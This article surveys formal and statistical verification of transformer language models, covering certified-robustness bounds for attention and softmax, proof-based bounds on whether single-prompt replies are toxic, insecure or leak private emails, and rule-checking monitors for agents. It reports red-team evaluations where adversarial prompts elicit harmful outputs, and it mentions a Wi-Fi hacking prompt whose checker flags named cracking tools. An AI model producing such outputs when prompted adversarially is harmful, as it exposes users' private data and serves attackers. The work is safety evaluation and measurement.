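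Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. In tests on Yelp by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, DeepT's advantage over CROWN-BaF depended heavily on the number of layers. With three layers, DeepT's average radius in straight-line distance was 0.194, against 0.137 for CROWN-BaF. With six, it was 0.088 against 0.0056, almost 16 times as large. With twelve, DeepT's average radius was 0.025.

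DeepT also produced the first certificates of transformers' robustness to synonym substitution in long texts, where every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts for which checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Adjusting the planes

The upper plane in the product example, $2q+k-2$, has a twin:

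$$qk \le -q+3k+3.$$

The twin plane is exact at $(3,-1)$, where the original was 6 too high, but it is 6 too high at $(1,2)$, where the original was exact. Each plane lies 1.5 above the product on average over the rectangle. Shi and colleagues had noticed this tie and used one of the two planes everywhere.

Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would be tighter, but the result has a crease, and the number of flat pieces multiplies as the verifier goes through the network. Liu and colleagues instead mix the planes in a method called BuFFeT:

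$$qk \le (1-\alpha)(2q+k-2) + \alpha(-q+3k+3), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Every such mixture is a valid bound. In the example with one input $t$, the mixture equals $2.5 + (0.5-6\alpha)t$. The original plane ($\alpha=0$) gives a maximum of 3 and its twin ($\alpha=1$) gives 8, but $\alpha = 1/12$ gives 2.5. The best mixture depends on how $q$ and $k$ vary together and on what the rest of the network does with their product. BuFFeT therefore has a separate $\alpha$ for each bound and tunes them by gradient descent to raise the final lower bound on the margin. It can stop tuning at any time and still have a valid bound. A faster version picks one plane or the other by a fixed rule.

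Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models, perturbing one word at a time in the $p=1$ distance. With one layer, the tuned version did about as well as CROWN-BaF. With six layers, its radii were up to 3.6 times as large, and on TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT, they were up to 2.7 times as large. The tuned version took between 33.5 and 96.9 times as long. On the six-layer SST model, it took about 16 minutes per radius instead of 11 seconds.

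Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tune the same mixture in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* and give the clearest argument for it. The plane with the smallest average gap may not be the best for a proof, because the proof depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest. Nobody knows that input in advance, so it makes sense to leave the planes adjustable. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound, but these did worse than the mixture in every setting and worse than fixed planes in some.

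Their gains were much smaller than BuFFeT's best cases. On models with one to three layers, mixing the planes raised the average radius by 0.3% to 10%. A single check on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes. I'd expect this difference in gains because these are averages on shallow models, while BuFFeT's largest gains are for individual sentences on deeper ones.

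### Treating the softmax as one function

Splitting the softmax into separate operations introduces errors that better planes for products don't remove. GaLileo instead bounds the softmax in one step, as a function of all the scores. As with interval bounds, the minimum and maximum of a word's attention weight are at known corners of the box of possible scores. GaLileo anchors a plane at each of these corners and computes the slope in each direction separately, which avoids having to consider exponentially more cases as sentences get longer.

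Zhang, Shen and colleagues report radii up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF in about the same time, although the largest ratio in their main comparison is 2.91. Most of the gains were smaller, and for three-layer SST models they were at most 9%.

A more serious problem is that the slopes printed in the paper don't always give a valid bound. Suppose there are two words, with the first score between 0 and 2 and the second between −2 and 0. The first word's weight is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. Raising the first score to 2 increases the weight to 0.88, and so does lowering the second to −2, so the formula gives a slope of 0.19 per unit in each direction. If both scores change by 2, the supposed lower bound is 1.26, but the true weight is 0.98. The soundness proof assumes that the separate increases can be added, which doesn't follow from the weight rising in each direction. Unless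 the code differs from the printed formula, GaLileo's radii aren't guaranteed. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, note that the original code isn't public.

Their own method solves a narrower problem exactly. Suppose the verifier has an interval for each score $s_j$, and a number $c_j$ for how much attention to word $j$ contributes to the margin. It needs the smallest possible value of

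$$\frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If all scores but one stay fixed, this ratio only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so its minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ words. The ratio is smallest when as much attention as possible goes to the words with the smallest $c_j$, so the verifier can sort the words by increasing $c_j$ and try only $K+1$ cut-off points, with scores at their upper ends before the cut-off and at their lower ends after it.

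For example, let three words have $c = (0,1,2)$ and scores between 0 and 1. The four cut-offs give 1, 0.64, 0.73 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.64. IBP bounds each attention weight separately, which gives a lower bound of only 0.47. Improving on 0.64 would require information beyond the intervals and the $c_j$, such as which scores can be high at the same time.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small image classifiers with one attention block, using MNIST images of handwritten digits split into 16 patches. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03. For classifying only 0s and 1s, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%, so solving the softmax problem exactly still left almost all of those images uncertified, even in a network this small.

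### Comparing the gains

DeepT's reported gain over CROWN-BaF is 28 times, GaLileo's is 3.24 and BuFFeT's is 3.6. These figures can't be used to rank the three methods, because the first is an average, the other two are best cases, and the models, sentences and distances differ. Model depth alone can change the result greatly, as DeepT's lead on Yelp showed.

Published accounts differ on whether DeepT outperforms its predecessor. Huang, Wei and colleagues write that DeepT is faster but doesn't give better verification results than the method of Shi and colleagues "based on backward propagation". They may mean the fully backward version of that method, which would be consistent with DeepT's clear lead over CROWN-BaF in the GaLileo tests.

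Some of the improvements can be combined because they tighten the bounds on different operations. Liu and colleagues combined two of them on a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius. Tuning the product planes raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average, a tighter softmax bound from 2023 raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%.

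## Why do these proofs stop short of frontier models, and what can be guaranteed there instead?

Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests of BuFFeT covered 1,400 verification tasks, but the encoders had at most six layers and only one word could vary at a time. BERT's standard base version, which is larger than the TinyBERT they tested, has 110 million parameters, according to *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). Mistral Large 4 has a trillion, about 9,000 times as many (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

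### One attention head is already hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far perturbed tokens can push a single attention head's output in a chosen direction when the head's weights are fixed. The problem is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query varies together with the keys and each token ranges over a box.

The proof uses maximum cut, the hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each corner of a box is a list of ±1 choices, so it can record which group each node belongs to. Ataei chooses the head's weights so that the score between query and key is largest at the corners that encode the best cut. A fast method for finding the head's largest output would therefore also solve maximum cut quickly. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even bound the output to within 1/200 of its range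 for every head whose score varies by between 1.12 and 2. Ataei leaves open whether round balls are as hard as boxes when there are more keys or the values also vary.

The problem becomes easy when the query is fixed. Let $s_j$ be the score of key $j$ and $h_j$ the size of its value in the chosen direction. The head's output exceeds $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Each key appears in only one term, so a program can maximise the terms separately and search for the largest $\lambda$ that the sum allows. This took a median of 0.13 seconds per case on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

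Word lists also allow an exact answer, because the program can try each candidate for the query word and solve a fixed-query problem each time. For ten words with nine options each, it needs fewer than 750 attention scores to cover 3.5 billion sentences. But this works only for a head that takes the word vectors directly as input. After one layer, the vector at each position depends on many words, so the next head no longer has a short, separate list for each position.

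Another weakness of linear bounds is that they add up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two operations contribute errors of $t^2$ and $1-t^2$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. Each error can be as large as 1, but their sum is always 1. A verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for a sum of 2, and no choice of straight lines avoids this. Ataei shows that every method that treats one operation at a time is loose in this way, whatever slopes it uses. Tuning the planes, as BuFFeT does, can therefore reduce the looseness but not eliminate it.

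Ataei's own certificate bounds the attention weights and the values jointly. For small perturbations, its error shrinks with the square of the radius. On every head of GPT-2 small it was tighter than linear bounds, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But each bound covers only a single head, under perturbations of the vectors that head reads. With a varying query, the median time per bound was 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. Bounding each of the 144 heads once for thirteen tokens would therefore take about 15 hours, and still wouldn't give a bound for the whole network.

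Even a perfect verifier might not produce many certificates. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that isolated failures are inevitable across so many possible inputs, and they cite the failures that attacks find. If they are right, the claim that a chatbot safely answers every prompt in a large set is usually false, and a better verifier would only return a counterexample.

### Replies have no single answer and no agreed test

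A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁶⁰ possible replies of 32 tokens. It usually picks each token at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far. The probability of a reply $t_1 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$\mu(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Certifying that a whole reply is robust would require a new certificate for every token, each for a longer input. When the model samples its tokens, there is also no single reply to preserve. Researchers therefore try to bound the probability that a reply has some property.

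That property needs a formal definition, and there is no agreed definition of "harmless" or "true". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. Researchers instead choose a checker, a program that passes or fails each reply, and prove statements about its results.

A checker can be very crude. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 3B which Python packages could hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained "hashcat", "aircrack-ng" or "scapy", so any proof that uses this checker covers only whether those words appear. One flagged reply warned that such hacking is illegal and then listed Scapy among packages for "network-related tasks". A harmful reply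 that named only other tools would have passed.

### Proofs for one prompt

A robustness certificate covers many inputs, while BEAVER covers the possible replies to a single prompt, with the model's weights and the checker fixed. Each step runs the model normally on a specific text, so BEAVER doesn't have to bound attention, and it works on models with tens of billions of parameters.

BEAVER builds a tree of replies. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text, runs the model on it once and adds every possible next token with its probability. When a reply is complete, the checker passes or fails it. Suppose replies with a total probability of 0.6 have passed, replies with 0.3 have failed, and 0.1 is still unexplored. The probability that the model complies is then between 0.6 and 0.7. These bounds are proven, not estimated, and more exploration can only narrow the interval. Wadhwa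 and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploration resolves every text above a given probability in fewer runs.

The BEAVER evaluation covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task, most of which included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as safe if BEAVER proves that the model meets the task's requirement with at least 90% probability, and as risky if it proves that the probability is below 90%.

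| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

When checking for toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sampled whole replies and added up their probabilities, and it used less than a quarter as many model runs. It took about two minutes per prompt.

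The proofs hold under narrow conditions. Replies could have at most 32 tokens, and a reply cut off at that point counted as complete. Longer replies are harder to verify because the number of texts to explore grows quickly with length. The bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and don't cover a product that uses another setting. BEAVER saves time by rejecting unfinished code as soon as it matches an insecure pattern. This is valid only if later tokens can't undo the match, which Wadhwa and colleagues assume for their code rules.

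For reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the BEAVER experiments fixed a sampled chain of reasoning as well as the prompt. Among chains whose drafted code passed the checker, BEAVER proved the final answer risky for 22% with one model and 49% with another, so reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to check its code.

Nazeri and colleagues look for much rarer failures. They also fix the prompt and build a tree of possible replies, but they first search the branches where harmful replies seem likely. They choose these branches by comparing the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless replies. The result is sound even if they choose badly, because the total probability of the harmful replies found can never exceed the true probability of harm.

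For the Wi-Fi prompt at temperature 1, with the choice limited to the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, ordinary sampling found no flagged reply in 1,000 generated tokens, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability is at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one reply in 23 million. A lower bound like this can prove that a model sometimes fails, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

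This proof assumes that once the beginning of a reply is flagged, it stays flagged whatever follows. That is true of a word list but may not be of a learned classifier. The second stage of the printed algorithm also never removes a finished reply from the tree, so it could count the same reply twice. The code presumably does remove it, since otherwise it could keep selecting that reply forever.

### Confidence statements about many prompts

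Lumos is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. For example, a user can draw a graph of related questions and turn random paths through it into conversations. The model, the checker and the distribution are fixed, while the prompts vary. The result is a confidence statement based on a sample. If all $n$ sampled prompts pass, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to

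$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

If a model passes all 300 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2%, so the test can't rule out one failure in a thousand. The calculation requires that the prompts be drawn independently from the stated distribution. It gives no guarantee for prompts from elsewhere, such as a jailbreak that someone invents later.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images, on driving scenes. On right turns in the rain, it gave incorrect and unsafe responses with at least 90% probability. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. In a similar calculation, Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that, for each of their five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in their distribution had a more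 than 10% chance of making the model reveal a leaked email address. In this combination, the bound for each prompt is proved, but the generalization from 300 prompts to the whole distribution is statistical.

RoMA, which Levy and colleagues adapted to language models, comes closer to the original robustness question. For a fixed model and sentence, it draws up to 1,000 random rewordings and estimates the share that keep the correct label. Two versions of BERT scored 97.18% and 96.60%. A sentence with a 97% score has no robustness certificate in the strict sense, because some of its rewordings change the label.

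RoMA's statistical argument assumes that the model's confidence in the runner-up label follows a normal distribution across the rewordings, if necessary after a transformation. This was true for 81.60% of sentences with one version of BERT and 75.07% with the other, so the argument doesn't apply to the rest. The assumption failed altogether for typos, but RoMA's estimate of 94.44% was still close to the 94.61% that Levy and colleagues found by checking every typo.

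They also compared RoMA with an exact method and found differences of at most one percentage point, but the exact method finished on only six small synthetic networks, none of them a language model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under regulation, treats this comparison as confirmation that statistical verification can meet the needs of "mission-critical domains" and gives no larger test. That conclusion goes too far, because RoMA estimated one network's failure rate at 9.64% when it was really 10.60%. An estimate with an error that large would be useless for a system that may fail only once in a million uses.

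### Proofs about a part or a substitute

Another approach is to verify something simpler than the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies circuits, which are small sets of connections that carry out one task inside a transformer. A solver could check these circuits directly in a model with about 8,000 parameters, but at the scale of GPT-2, the products of queries and keys made the formulas too hard for it.

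Somani therefore changed the larger model by removing its layer normalisation and replacing the circuit's attention with a fixed program that selects positions by their tokens and order. The resulting circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It is provably correct on a list of 1,280 prompts. A second proof shows that the choice stays the same when each coordinate of the model's last internal vector changes by up to 0.01. That vector comes after all the attention layers, so this proof doesn't cover changes to the words in the prompt.

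A proof about a circuit's choices applies to the full model only if the two make the same choice on every input in the stated set. Somani's modified model meets this condition on all 1,280 prompts, but the proof doesn't extend to the original model or to other prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the 1,280. The proof also doesn't fully explain how the model works. With the replaced attention heads disabled, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts, so it has another way to reach the answer.

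Small circuits may not exist for every task. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The only circuit that made no errors on new prompts used all 144 attention heads.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing a transformer with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that assigns a number to each string. Algorithms for analysing these machines already exist. They start with a one-layer decoder and compute its attention one token at a time, much as ARC-Tran does. (Their printed formula divides by the total attention weight twice, an error that is easy to correct.) They then tabulate the model's output for every combination of prefix and suffix up to a chosen length, and fit an automaton to the table.

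If the fit is exact, the automaton agrees with the transformer on every string up to that length. Otherwise, results about the automaton apply to the transformer only with an allowance for the error. For example, if their probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total and the automaton produces forbidden strings with probability 0.02, the transformer produces them with probability at most 0.03. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three-token beginnings alone would need more than 10¹⁴ rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real transformers.

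### Is formal verification infeasible?

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2026), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, call formal verification "computationally infeasible for modern LLMs" because it takes exponential time and needs access to the weights. The objection about time applies to complete verifiers. CROWN-BaF and its successors avoid exponential time, but they fail on deep models, mostly because their bounds are too loose. The need for weights is an obstacle only for outsiders examining a closed model.

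BEAVER proves bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters, so the claim does not hold in general. But BEAVER covers only one prompt at a time. Levy and colleagues had robustness to changed inputs in mind, and their claim still fits the evidence there.

Chaudhary and colleagues cite Singh and Chawla's *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) for the view that formal guarantees are essential to users' safety and trust, but they regard statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a broader programme, in which a verifier shows that an AI system or its output meets a safety specification, relative to a formal model of the world. The ideal guarantee is a proof, but the programme also allows weaker quantitative ones. A proof about the output alone does not require understanding the network.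 For instance, a verifier could check a program written by a language model without access to the model's weights.

The same idea works for agents, which act through software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that check an agent's behaviour against rules about the order of events, taking milliseconds per rule. These monitors don't need bounds on attention, but somebody still has to translate what people want into formal rules, which the survey lists as an open problem.
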